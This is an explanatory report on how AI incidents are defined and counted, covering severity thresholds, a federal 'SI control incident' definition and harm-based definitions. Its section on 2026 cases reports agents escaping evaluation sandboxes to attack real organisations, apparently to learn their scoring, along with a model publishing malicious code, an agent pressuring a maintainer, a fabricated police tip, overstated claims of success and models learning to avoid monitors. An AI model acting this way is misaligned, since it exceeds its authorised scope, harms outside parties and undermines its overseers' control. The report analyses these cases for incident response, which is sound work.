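The cases from 2025 support the first argument fairly well. In July, xAI had to run experiments on the added instructions to find which lines caused the posts. OpenAI's measurements looked healthy while the model was getting worse. The evidence on control is more mixed, because OpenAI could restore an earlier version of the whole model, and xAI disabled Grok on X without affecting other services that used its models.

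The book's evidence consists of three invented scenarios, two of which have an attacker because they involve prompt injection. In the third, which has no attacker, one company builds a model, a second retrains it with wrongly labelled data, and a third acts on the resulting errors and loses a business partner's trust. In the bad version, nobody has kept records of the retraining, so the developer insists that its original model is fine and the investigation stalls. In the good version, another AI finds the faulty labels and repairs the model before any person intervenes. The bad version is easy to believe, but the good version is a hope about future technology, and the institute presents no test of it.

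These are mainly arguments for better logs and more precise off-switches. The institute says its proposals extend the existing frameworks rather than replace them. Even with perfect logs, OpenAI would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much, and the institute leaves that decision to each organisation, based on its tolerance for risk.

### Ten thousand violations a day

Any such definition has to be practical at the scale of a popular chatbot. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 breaks the developer's specification, that is 10,000 violations a day. If each took ten minutes to record and assess, the company would need more than 200 full-time analysts.

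One in 10,000 is a plausible rate for a single kind of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, compares forecast and actual rates on a chart marked from 1 to 100 per 100,000 conversation turns. One in 10,000, or ten per 100,000, is in the middle of that scale.

Rates can be far higher when all kinds of misbehaviour are counted together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 54,218 real programming tasks from the company's own staff. The model redid the last step of each task in a simulation, and another AI system checked for misaligned behaviour. That system flagged 13.62% of the tasks, or roughly 7,400, at severity 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI says low-severity misbehaviour includes overstating confidence or claiming success too readily. The system flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3, which means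 behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, and none at severity 4.

These figures come from programming tasks in which the model can act, so they don't apply directly to a chatbot that answers questions. But they show how much work a severity threshold can save. There were more than 200 minor flags for every serious one, and a team that individually reviewed only those at severity 3 and above would have had 34 cases to read.

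A chatbot provider could narrow its 10,000 daily violations down to incidents in three steps. It first records each violation as an event, which software can do. It then groups the events that seem to have the same cause. Finally, it applies a threshold to each group. For example, a group could count as an incident if its violations could seriously injure someone or if a recent change has made the service unreliable for many people. The figures in this table are invented.

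| Violations in one day | Likely cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9,300 overconfident answers, the usual number | A known weakness of the model | Events; the training team tracks the rate |
| 640 wrong opening times for one chain of shops | An out-of-date document | Events; the chain replaces the document |
| 52 doses far too high for a child, all in Portuguese | Yesterday's update | One incident |
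| 8 answers that encourage self-harm | Unknown | One incident, which staff split if they find separate causes |

The company declares two incidents. The group of 52 matters more than the group of 640, so the number of outputs alone is a poor threshold. A purely statistical alarm has a similar fault, because it can detect a real change that isn't urgent. If violations occur independently, a daily total of 10,000 will normally vary by about a hundred either way, so a rise to 10,500 almost certainly has a real cause. The rise still doesn't need an urgent response if the extra 500 outputs are overconfident answers about football.

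Grouping has drawbacks. The cause is often unknown on the first day, so staff have to group outputs by what they can see, such as the language, the model version and the time of the last update, and regroup them later. Grouping also makes a failure that reached 52 parents look the same in the statistics as one that reached a single parent. The GPT-4o update would count as one incident, although it may have affected millions of conversations. The incident record should therefore say how many outputs and people it covers.

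The first step also relies on software to find the violations, and that software can make mistakes. Suppose a checker catches all 10,000 violations but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 acceptable conversations. It will produce about 100,000 false flags, so a company that published all its flags as violations would report about eleven times the true number.

A provider that only wants to measure a rate can avoid some of this work by sampling. OpenAI has used roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model to estimate how often its models misbehave in real use. A sample of 200,000 would contain about twenty examples of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. But it could easily contain none of the eight answers about self-harm, which make up fewer than one in ten million. A provider therefore still needs to search all its traffic for the worst outputs.

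### Developers who write their own rules

A company that counts violations of its own specification has considerable control over the count. Suppose two developers sell identical models, and each model flatters users 10,000 times a day. The first developer's specification forbids flattery and the second's doesn't mention it, so the first counts 10,000 violations a day and the second counts none. The second has a better record because its specification requires less, which gives the first a reason to weaken its rule, for example by changing "must not" to "should avoid".

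In cybersecurity, a compromise such as the theft of a customer file is an incident whatever the company's rules say. Most bad outputs without an attacker involve no compromise, so they count as incidents only if they violate the system's specification. If the specification is weak, some bad outputs won't be counted.

A developer can also affect the count without changing the specification, because it decides which kinds of misbehaviour to look for, how its checking software judges them and where to set the severity threshold. OpenAI increased the number of misalignment categories it tracks from 6 to 11 for the Astra system card. It also warned that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. A developer that looks for more kinds of misbehaviour will normally find more of it, so OpenAI's change went against the incentive to keep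 the numbers low, although one example does not show that the incentive is weak.

Publishing the rules helps outsiders a little. Anyone can read the Model Spec and argue that OpenAI's models have broken it, and xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May episode. But outsiders see only the answers that users choose to share, and a published rule can still be vague. For example, xAI appealed to its "core values", which gave critics little to check a particular post against.

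Reports from other people would be a stronger check. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) proposed a mandatory, federally supervised repository where investigators could follow up first-hand reports. She also suggested a channel that removes names, so engineers could describe failures without fear of reprisal. Aviation has similar arrangements. McGregor pointed out that governments use a lot of AI and so have their own interest in collecting records of accidents and malfunctions. As large customers, they could presumably also ask for them in their contracts.

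An engineer reporting a failure needs to know what counts as one. If the repository accepted only violations of the developer's own specification, the developer would still decide what counts as a failure, even with better supervision. The repository would need a list of reportable outcomes that the developer cannot edit, such as dangerous medical advice or the disclosure of personal data. NIST's category for malfunctions does not depend on developers' rules because it requires harm instead.

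Self-written rules are still useful inside a company. Staff can use them to decide when to act before anyone has been hurt, and the company can track its own record over time if it notes which version of the rules and which checking software produced each figure. McGregor recommended separating the amount of harm from the amount of use, much as road safety experts count accidents per mile. If a developer's violations rise from 10,000 to 15,000 a day while its conversations double, its violation rate has fallen by a quarter.

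## AI agents that act outside their instructions

A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose does damage only if someone follows its advice, but an AI agent can use its tools to carry out a bad plan itself. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a definition of an "SI control incident", a case in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do.

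"SI" stands for super intelligence. The term implies no particular level of capability, because an executive order tells federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The definition is part of a voluntary document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying the document is for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". The practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

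### The definition, part by part

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator imposed "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight".

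Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* mentions a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place orders. Suppose a company asks such an agent to find the cheapest supplier of 500 office chairs, and the agent buys the chairs.

**"Uninstructed"** means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. The company asked for a comparison and no outsider told the agent to buy, so the purchase was uninstructed, even though the agent was pursuing the company's goal of getting cheap chairs.

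In the agencies' definition, "compromise" applies to the operator's own limits, whereas in the compromise test it applies to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The purchase leaves every file secret, unaltered and available, but it breaks the limit on what the agent may do.

The limits on an agent can be rules or technical barriers. A company that wants an agent to compare products without buying them may write "do not place orders", which is an explicit policy, or rely on the word "compare", which leaves the policy implicit. A spending cap on the payment account would be a technical barrier, or control. An agent can therefore cause a control incident by violating a policy, even if no technical barrier was in place.

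The limit must also either set the task scope or protect human oversight. Task scope is the work the operator wants done and the systems on which the agent may do it. Human oversight is people's ability to see what the agent is doing and stop it. The purchase exceeds the task scope, and if the company requires a manager to approve every payment, it also bypasses oversight. If the agent addresses suppliers by their first names, against the company's style guide, it breaks a policy that serves neither purpose. The definition is therefore narrower than the policy test in FISMA, which, read literally, covers violations of any acceptable use policy.

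"Significant" is the least precise element, as neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA reports a threshold for it. Buying 500 chairs without permission probably qualifies, but ordering one free fabric sample probably does not.

The agencies also define an "SI control near-miss" as an event that fell short of an incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If the purchasing agent fills in the order form and an employee stops it before it submits the form, that is a near-miss. An order that the agent submits and the bank declines is harder to classify. The spending control held, which suggests a near-miss, but the agent had already broken the rule against placing orders, which suggests an incident.

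"Reasonably foreseeable" covers more cases than "imminent". A company might discover, before its agent tries to buy anything, that it forgot to set a spending cap. If that oversight counts as an event, it could be a near-miss even though the agent did nothing wrong.

### How it differs from the federal definition

The agencies present their definition alongside the statutory one. National Law Review describes cybersecurity incidents as happening to a system or its information, and SI control incidents as starting with the AI system itself.

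| Question | FISMA incident | SI control incident |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen? | Something endangers a security property, or someone violates a rule | An agent compromises a limit set by its operator |
| Which rules count? | Laws, security policies and procedures, acceptable use policies | Limits on task scope and those that ensure human oversight |
| Is an attacker involved? | Not necessarily | Not as the source of the instruction |
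| Does imminent danger count? | Yes, as an incident | Only as a near-miss |
| Does lawful authority matter? | Yes, in the compromise test | The definition does not mention it |
| Must anyone suffer harm? | No | No |

The contrast between target and source fits typical cases better than it fits the law. FISMA's definition of an incident does not require a target, and an agent that breaks a developer's written security procedure arguably already meets its policy test. The new term is still useful because it separates such cases by cause, so a team can look for a fault in the agent before looking for an intruder.

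A definition based on task scope also restores a policy test, which the JCDC had left out of its definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. The pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose did not break the rules used in this test. It is usually easier to tell whether an agent has exceeded its task scope than whether it has violated its developer's specification, because the scope is specific to a job, whereas the specification describes good behaviour in general.

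Some control incidents do not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation. A case reported in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* seems to fit. Anthropic said that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Police tip lines accept messages from strangers, so the tip need not have compromised any police system. If nobody had instructed the model to send it, the tip was an unauthorised communication with an outside party, and it was significant because officers could have acted on it.

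### Why a hijacked agent counts as instructed

The agencies treat an agent's actions under prompt injection as instructed, even though its operator never wanted them, because an adversary gave the instruction. They treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model the same way.

In the earlier example, an assistant reads a company's email. If a supplier hides instructions in an invoice and the assistant obeys them by emailing him the salary file, the company has a cybersecurity incident but no SI control incident. If the supplier instead hides nothing and asks in the invoice why labour costs have risen, and the assistant attaches the salary file to its reply because that answers the question fully, the company has both an SI control incident and a loss of confidentiality.

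Separate categories are useful because the two causes need different repairs. When an assistant follows hidden instructions in a supplier's email, the company should block the supplier, search for similar emails and limit what incoming text can make the assistant do. When the assistant discloses information unprompted, there is no attacker to block. The urgent step is to pause the other copies, because the same model may behave the same way wherever the company uses it. A shared category would also distort statistics, because a wave of malicious emails would look like a decline in the reliability of agents.

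Responders can apply this distinction only once they know the cause. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays a criticism from an employee of BeyondTrust, an identity security company, in an article his employer sponsored. He argued that the exclusion is hard to apply because usually nobody knows the agent's intent when the incident happens. Investigators have an account, its permissions and a list of actions. In the salary example, the mail server's log would look much the same in both versions.

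That is a good reason to delay the label but a weaker reason to drop the distinction, since security teams often learn the cause of an incident late. A team can stop the agent and protect the file before reading the invoice. The agencies recommend keeping the agent's reasoning traces and tool calls, which should help, although a model's explanation of its own conduct can be wrong.

Cases are harder to classify when an agent pursues an attacker's goal by steps the attacker did not request. Suppose the supplier uses hidden instructions to ask only for a list of unpaid invoices, and the assistant breaks into a colleague's account to complete it. An operator who sets a goal does not instruct every step an agent takes towards it, or very few actions would count as uninstructed. The same reasoning should apply to an attacker's goal, which would make the break-in uninstructed. National Law Review's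 summary leaves some room for this reading, since it says that injected actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's earlier plans for a document on agents' "unintended actions" and a revision of SP 800-61. "Unintended" includes a hijacked agent's actions, because the operator did not intend them. The later change to "uninstructed" excludes them.

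### Four cases from 2026

In a TechRadar article, the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026 of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation. Including other documented instances, his tally is over 80. About half reached an outside party. Four cases show that the operator and the outside organisation can label the same occurrence differently.

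**OpenAI agents at Hugging Face.** Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The evaluation was supposed to be isolated from the internet. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

For OpenAI, this was an SI control incident because the agents acted outside their task and left their enclosure. The definition covers "one or more" agents, so 700 participants still make one incident. Accounts of the motive differ, but the break-in would have been outside the task under either one. Lebanon24 repeats a report that the agents wanted solutions to problems they could not solve, while METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

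For Hugging Face, the attack was an ordinary compromise. The platform disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Until then, the public knew of a cybersecurity incident, but nobody had established that it was also a control incident. The victim of a break-in loses time and money, but neither TechRadar nor Lebanon24 describes any further loss to the platform's users.

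An OpenAI agent visited the online portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar calls the episode a breach and says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later. If the portal was outside the agent's assigned task, the visit was uninstructed and, given what such a portal protects, probably significant. That would make it a control incident.

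Whether the Australian side counts as an event or an incident depends on what the agent accessed. Opening even one patient's record is a loss of confidentiality, while reading a public page compromises nothing. TechRadar calls it a "breach", which implies a loss of confidentiality, but the article does not describe any records, so it does not establish that a patient was harmed.

**Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations.** Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. TechRadar says one of those systems belonged to a security vendor.

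The breached organisations had cybersecurity incidents, and so did the owners of the 15 systems that ran unauthorised code. It is less clear whether Anthropic had a control incident. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a contestant breaks into practice systems to find hidden text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* relays Anthropic's explanation that the prompt said there was no internet access and set no boundaries on access. The model treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

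On that account, Anthropic had told the model to attack what it found, and the model found the wrong targets. The attacks are better seen as uninstructed, because Anthropic's instruction concerned a simulated target and nobody there had directed an attack on a real company, though one can argue that the instruction covered them. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the episode a clear case of "unauthorized resource acquisition". It also reports that the model continued after noting a problem during its reasoning, which weakens the defence that it made an honest mistake. The episode was probably a control incident, but only because the definition includes implicit limits.

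On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute tested agents on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, and the institute recorded 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and pressed a maintainer, who approves changes to the project, to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

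Eurasia Review describes this as a near miss, which is reasonable if the term means that harm was narrowly avoided. Under the agencies' definition, it was more than a near miss because the agent had already exceeded the task scope by taking its attack outside the exercise to a real person, regardless of what the maintainer decided. For the institute, it was a control incident in which the attack failed.

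For the project, this was a near miss under the EU's NIS2 directive, because the maintainer prevented the compromise. One could call it a full incident under FISMA, on the grounds that malicious code awaiting approval is an imminent danger. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, reports the institute's view that in several cases human vigilance made the difference between failure and success. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. A record of only successful attacks would therefore miss those that failed only because one person was paying attention.

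| Case | For the operator | For the outside party | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident | The intrusion and its costs; no further loss described |
| Medicare portal | Control incident, if the portal was outside the task | Cybersecurity incident, if "breach" is accurate | Not established |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Probably a control incident | Cybersecurity incident at three organisations and on 15 systems | Unauthorised code ran; further damage not established |
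| UK test | Control incident | NIS2 near miss; arguably an incident under FISMA | None found |

These cases do not show how often agents in ordinary products act outside their instructions. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the testers chose conditions to bring out the agents' full capabilities. Lebanon24 cites one laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, about one in 23,500. Differences between the evaluations partly explain the large gap between the two rates.

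### Authority when the operator left the way open

Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures. TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet. It is therefore unclear whether the models acted "without lawful authority", a condition of the federal compromise test.

Authority to enter a system normally comes from its owner. Anthropic could authorise attacks on its own practice machines but not on three outside parties, whether on purpose or by mistake. If a firm hires someone to test its locks and gives him the wrong street number, the neighbour has still had a break-in. The tester's honest belief may affect whether anyone blames him, but it gives him no right to be in the neighbour's house. Congress did not make intent part of the definition.

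The operator's mistake matters more to the question of instruction, since it changes what the agent was told. Authority and instruction can therefore come apart:

| | The agent had permission to use the system | The system's owner gave no permission |
|---|---|---|
| Someone instructed the action | An ordinary, approved security test | The GTG-1002 espionage campaign |
| Nobody instructed the action | The purchasing agent uses its employer's payment account to buy chairs | The attack on Hugging Face |

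Anthropic's evaluations belong in the right-hand column, somewhere between the two rows. A test based only on access would miss some control incidents, such as the one involving the purchasing agent. The agent had a valid login to an account the company had given it for other work, so a monitor that looked for intruders would have found nothing unusual.

An agent's action can count as a control incident even if an operator's mistake, such as a misconfigured test, made it possible. One of the agencies' examples of a control incident is an agent that exploits a weakness "introduced by human error". The agencies also tell operators to build controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

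### How much "implicit" and "significant" leave open

No operator can list everything an agent must not do. A company that asks an agent to book a flight will not think to forbid it from cancelling other passengers' tickets to free a seat, but it would be absurd to treat the cancellations as permitted. Implicit policies prohibit such actions even when no written rule does. A laboratory that writes its own rules therefore cannot avoid control incidents simply by writing fewer prohibitions.

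People usually discover an implicit policy after someone has broken it, so an embarrassed operator can decide that an agent broke no rule, and a critic can decide that any unwelcome action broke one. A reasonable check would be to ask whether the staff who set the task would have ruled out the action if someone had described it to them beforehand. Anthropic's staff would surely have ruled out attacks on real companies, but they might have disagreed about whether an agent could look up a hint on a public website.

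Operators can remove much of this doubt in advance by defining each agent's security boundary and scope of action, as the agencies recommend. This makes many implicit limits explicit. In the purchasing example, one sentence about orders would have removed the doubt.

"Significant" could refer to the consequences of an action or to the importance of the limit it broke. If it refers to consequences, the definition again includes a harm test, though only implicitly. An agent that switched off its own monitoring for an hour and did nothing else would then cause no control incident, even though the operator could not see what it was doing. Judging by the importance of the limit fits the definition better, since human oversight is one of the two things the definition is meant to protect.

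Either reading leaves laboratories a lot of discretion, so two with identical agents could report very different numbers. One possible threshold is level 3 on OpenAI's severity scale for programming tasks, which includes deleting stored data without asking. Applying it still takes judgment, but staff can compare a new case with examples.

### The ten key practices

The agencies grouped their recommendations into five stages, which National Law Review sets out in detail.

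| Stage | Practices | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give agents only the access they need; build fast ways to stop them; start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitor the model, the software around it, its host computer and the network; keep the monitors out of the agent's reach |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve evidence; shut down the affected agent and pause similar ones; revoke the credentials it obtained |
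| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified copies; check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8, 9 and 10 | Notify affected parties; meet legal reporting duties; share information with the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Much of this is standard incident response, and the agencies based it on Revision 3 of NIST's guide. They added steps for incidents whose source is a model. Investigators should preserve the model's weights as evidence and keep a record of actions that the controls rejected. If they use AI to help check the facts, they should include models from outside the family under investigation, presumably because related models may share the same faults.

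If a developer responds to an incident during training by penalising the model for every bad action the monitor catches, the model might learn to avoid the monitor and keep the behaviour. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", procedures that neither reinforce the pattern behind the incident nor make later misconduct harder to detect.

### What the affected outsiders get

Mitiga's executive praises the agencies for applying incident response to a new kind of failure, but he objects that they wrote for the handful of frontier laboratories rather than the tens of thousands of companies that use what those laboratories build. He lists outside organisations that agents reached, none of which was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

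He points out that the definition excludes agents that an adversary has hijacked, and that the recommended monitoring leaves out the identity layer, meaning the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which an agent acts on other companies' systems. The logs on those systems are valuable independent evidence because the agent did not write them. His company sells security services to the businesses he has in mind, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about evidence is sound.

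His claim that the document does not cover the victims is overstated. Under Practice 8.1, laboratories should notify parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited. According to National Law Review, this includes third parties that were not the final target, and laboratories should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams. Victims also do not need a new definition to act, since he himself advises them to treat such an event as an intrusion and report it as a cybersecurity incident.

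The main weakness of these practices is timing. They are voluntary, and neither article mentions a deadline for notifying victims. Anthropic's false police tip went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. If logs were kept that long, Australia would have had six days left to save its earliest records, and the three companies might have had no records left.

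Late notice also delays repairs that only the victim can make. Under Practice 6.4, a laboratory should revoke credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves out any password or access token that belongs to someone else. BeyondTrust's employee illustrated the danger with OpenCode, a service for coding agents, which exposed some users' access keys for other AI providers in October 2026. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. The exposure did not require an agent to misbehave, but a key that an agent obtains is just as usable until its owner learns of the loss and cancels the key.

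The definition could also affect notification, because a laboratory that applies the practices only to SI control incidents may decide that Practice 8.1 does not cover a hijacked agent. The affected organisation would have lost the same data whether or not the agent was hijacked. A laboratory should therefore decide whether to notify based on what the agent reached, and determine who instructed it during the investigation.

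## Definitions that require harm or a risk of harm

Several of the best-known definitions written for AI start from harm, including those from the OECD, the AI Incident Database and the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Neither the federal definition of an incident nor the agencies' definition of an SI control incident requires that anyone suffered harm.

| Question | OECD: "AI incident" | AI Incident Database: "incident" | EU AI Act: "serious incident" |
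|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen? | Actual harm, including breaches of certain rights | Harm or near harm that someone alleges | A serious harm on the Act's list, or a breach of certain legal obligations |
| To whom or what? | People, groups, organisations, communities, infrastructure, property, the environment | People, property or the environment | People, infrastructure, property, the environment |
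| How close is the link to AI? | The AI's development, use or malfunction leads to the harm, "directly or indirectly" | An AI system "is implicated" | An "incident or malfunctioning" of the AI leads to the result, "directly or indirectly" |
| Do near misses count? | Only as hazards | Yes | No |

### What must happen, and how AI must be involved

The OECD published its definitions after reviewing more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists four groups of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting certain rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to a company's reputation.

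The OECD's wording covers the "use" of an AI system as well as its malfunction, and Perset and Aranda include deliberate misuse. An AI incident therefore occurs when a victim loses money to a phishing letter written with a chatbot, or when a child falls ill from the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose.

The AI Incident Database requires less proof. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." Because the harm need only be alleged, editors can add a case before a court or an investigator has established the facts, but they can also add a false accusation. "Implicated" is a looser standard than "caused", which suits editors who work from news reports and can rarely inspect the system.

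Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act has the highest threshold. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- serious harm to property or the environment.

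The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms, such as "irreversible", vague or undefined. If an AI system causes a two-day power cut and engineers then restore the supply, the disruption is serious but hard to call irreversible.

The third result in the EU definition, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, does not require harm. Suppose a company's hiring software unlawfully marks down applicants over fifty, and one of them had already accepted a better job elsewhere. She may have lost nothing, but the company has still infringed such an obligation. The OECD's list also includes breaches of law, but classifies them as harms. The OECD's separate definition of a "serious AI incident" requires a serious breach. The EU text does not say that an infringement must be serious, so, read literally, it counts even a minor one as a serious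 incident.

The European Commission issued draft guidance on the EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" in September 2025. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives the draft's examples of an "incident or malfunction", which include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. These examples are useful because the definition itself uses the word "incident".

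The Commission's draft guidance counts harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes a case in which an AI system analyses a patient's data incorrectly and a doctor then makes a harmful decision based on the result. The provider would have to report the incident even though the doctor made the decision. The same applies if a bank refuses a loan because of a flawed AI assessment.

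Under Article 73 of the Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must tell national authorities about any serious incident. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link between the system and the incident is enough to require a report. Providers normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone may have died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of infrastructure.

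The Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The duty will probably have little effect until those rules apply. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a similar duty under another article. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

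### Where failures without harm go

All the non-binding schemes have a category for failures that hurt nobody. The OECD calls this an AI hazard, defined as an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The definition covers near misses and, because it includes circumstances, lasting conditions such as a flaw in a model's design. The category is therefore about as broad as the FIPS 200 definition of an incident, which includes anything that "potentially" jeopardises security. A list of hazards can help a regulator decide what to watch, but an operator could not start an emergency response for each one.

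The AI Incident Database counts a near miss as an incident and uses "issue" for harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". McGregor and colleagues introduced the term because reports that did not qualify as incidents had accumulated in the review queue. One concerned research on altered stop signs that fool a vision system. The editors rejected it as an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness on a road.

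McGregor and colleagues compare AI issues to vulnerabilities in computer security, and AI incidents to exposures. The comparison is approximate, since the theft of a password that nobody uses is a security incident but may involve neither harm nor near harm.

The database also has "variants", which are easy to confuse with issues. A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on file. If a translation program insults a thousand users in the same way, the editors can attach the later cases to the original entry. Variants are repeats of harmful incidents, so they do not cover failures without harm.

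*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reports that the database's editors planned to align their "issue" category with the OECD's "hazard" category. The disagreement about near misses would remain, because the database would still count them as incidents.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes harm that happened, which it calls a "harm event", from harm that could happen, which it calls a "harm issue" (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*). It does not use "incident" for either. A near-miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent and only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm.

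In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define incidents as events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which "could have but did not ultimately result in harm". They class flaws that have not yet produced either kind of event as issues. They offer this only as a working definition and do not claim that it is ready to apply.

Hoffmann and Frase illustrate their terms with a self-driving car that fails to recognise a red light. The table also includes the other schemes, although Wei and Heim wrote theirs for general-purpose AI.

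| After the car passes the red light | OECD | AI Incident Database | CSET | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It injures a pedestrian | Incident | Incident | Harm event | Incident |
| The pedestrian jumps clear | Hazard | Incident | Harm issue (near-miss) | Incident |
| Nobody is near the crossing | Hazard | Unclear | Harm issue | Unclear |

The EU definition covers only the first row, and only if the injury is serious. In the last row, it is unclear how much one may change the facts when asking what "could have" happened. If someone had been crossing, the car could have hit them, but by that reasoning almost every software error is a near miss. The database does list "Uber Autonomous Cars Running Red Lights", which Paeth and colleagues cite as an example of near harm.

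### A leaked model that nobody is known to have misused

Suppose a company builds a model that finds security flaws in software. An intruder copies the weights and posts them on a public website, where 400 people download them before the site removes the file. Six months later, the company has found no sign that anyone has misused the model. Under the federal definition, this was an incident as soon as the intruder copied the weights, because they were no longer confidential.

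The OECD counts financial loss and violations of industrial property rights as harm to property, and the company whose model weights were stolen has lost something valuable. But the harm must come from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, and this harm came from the theft of one. The more natural reading is that the leak is an AI hazard, because any of the downloaders could plausibly use the model to attack someone. One could argue that "development" includes keeping the weights safe, which would make the leak an AI incident.

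**AI Incident Database.** The leak is most likely an issue. Editors could call the company's loss a harm and the model "implicated" in it, but they rejected the stop-sign research because nobody had exploited the weakness, and the same reasoning applies here. The phrase "or be detected" fits this case, since the downloaders may have done damage that nobody has traced to the model. If the company keeps the leak secret, the database will have no entry for it.

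Under the EU AI Act, the leak of the model's weights is probably not a serious incident. Nobody has died, no infrastructure has failed, and the theft did not result from a malfunction of the model. The answer could change if the company had trained the model on personal data that outsiders can extract from the weights, because the leak might then involve an infringement of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The company would still have to decide whether a theft of weights is an "incident" of the AI system.

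Suppose one of the downloaders uses the model to break into a hospital, which has to cancel surgeries. Under the OECD's definition this is an AI incident, because misuse is a form of use. It also counts as an incident for the database if a published report connects the attack to AI. The EU definition is harder to apply, because "malfunctioning" does not describe a model that worked exactly as its developer intended.

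The hospital may never learn which model the attacker used. In that case, investigators would record the attack without connecting it to the leak, which would remain classified as a hazard or an issue. Wei and Heim's definition also fits this case poorly. They exclude security incidents in which an outsider compromises an AI system, and even without that exclusion, nobody could say that the leak "did not ultimately result in harm" while 400 strangers still have the file.

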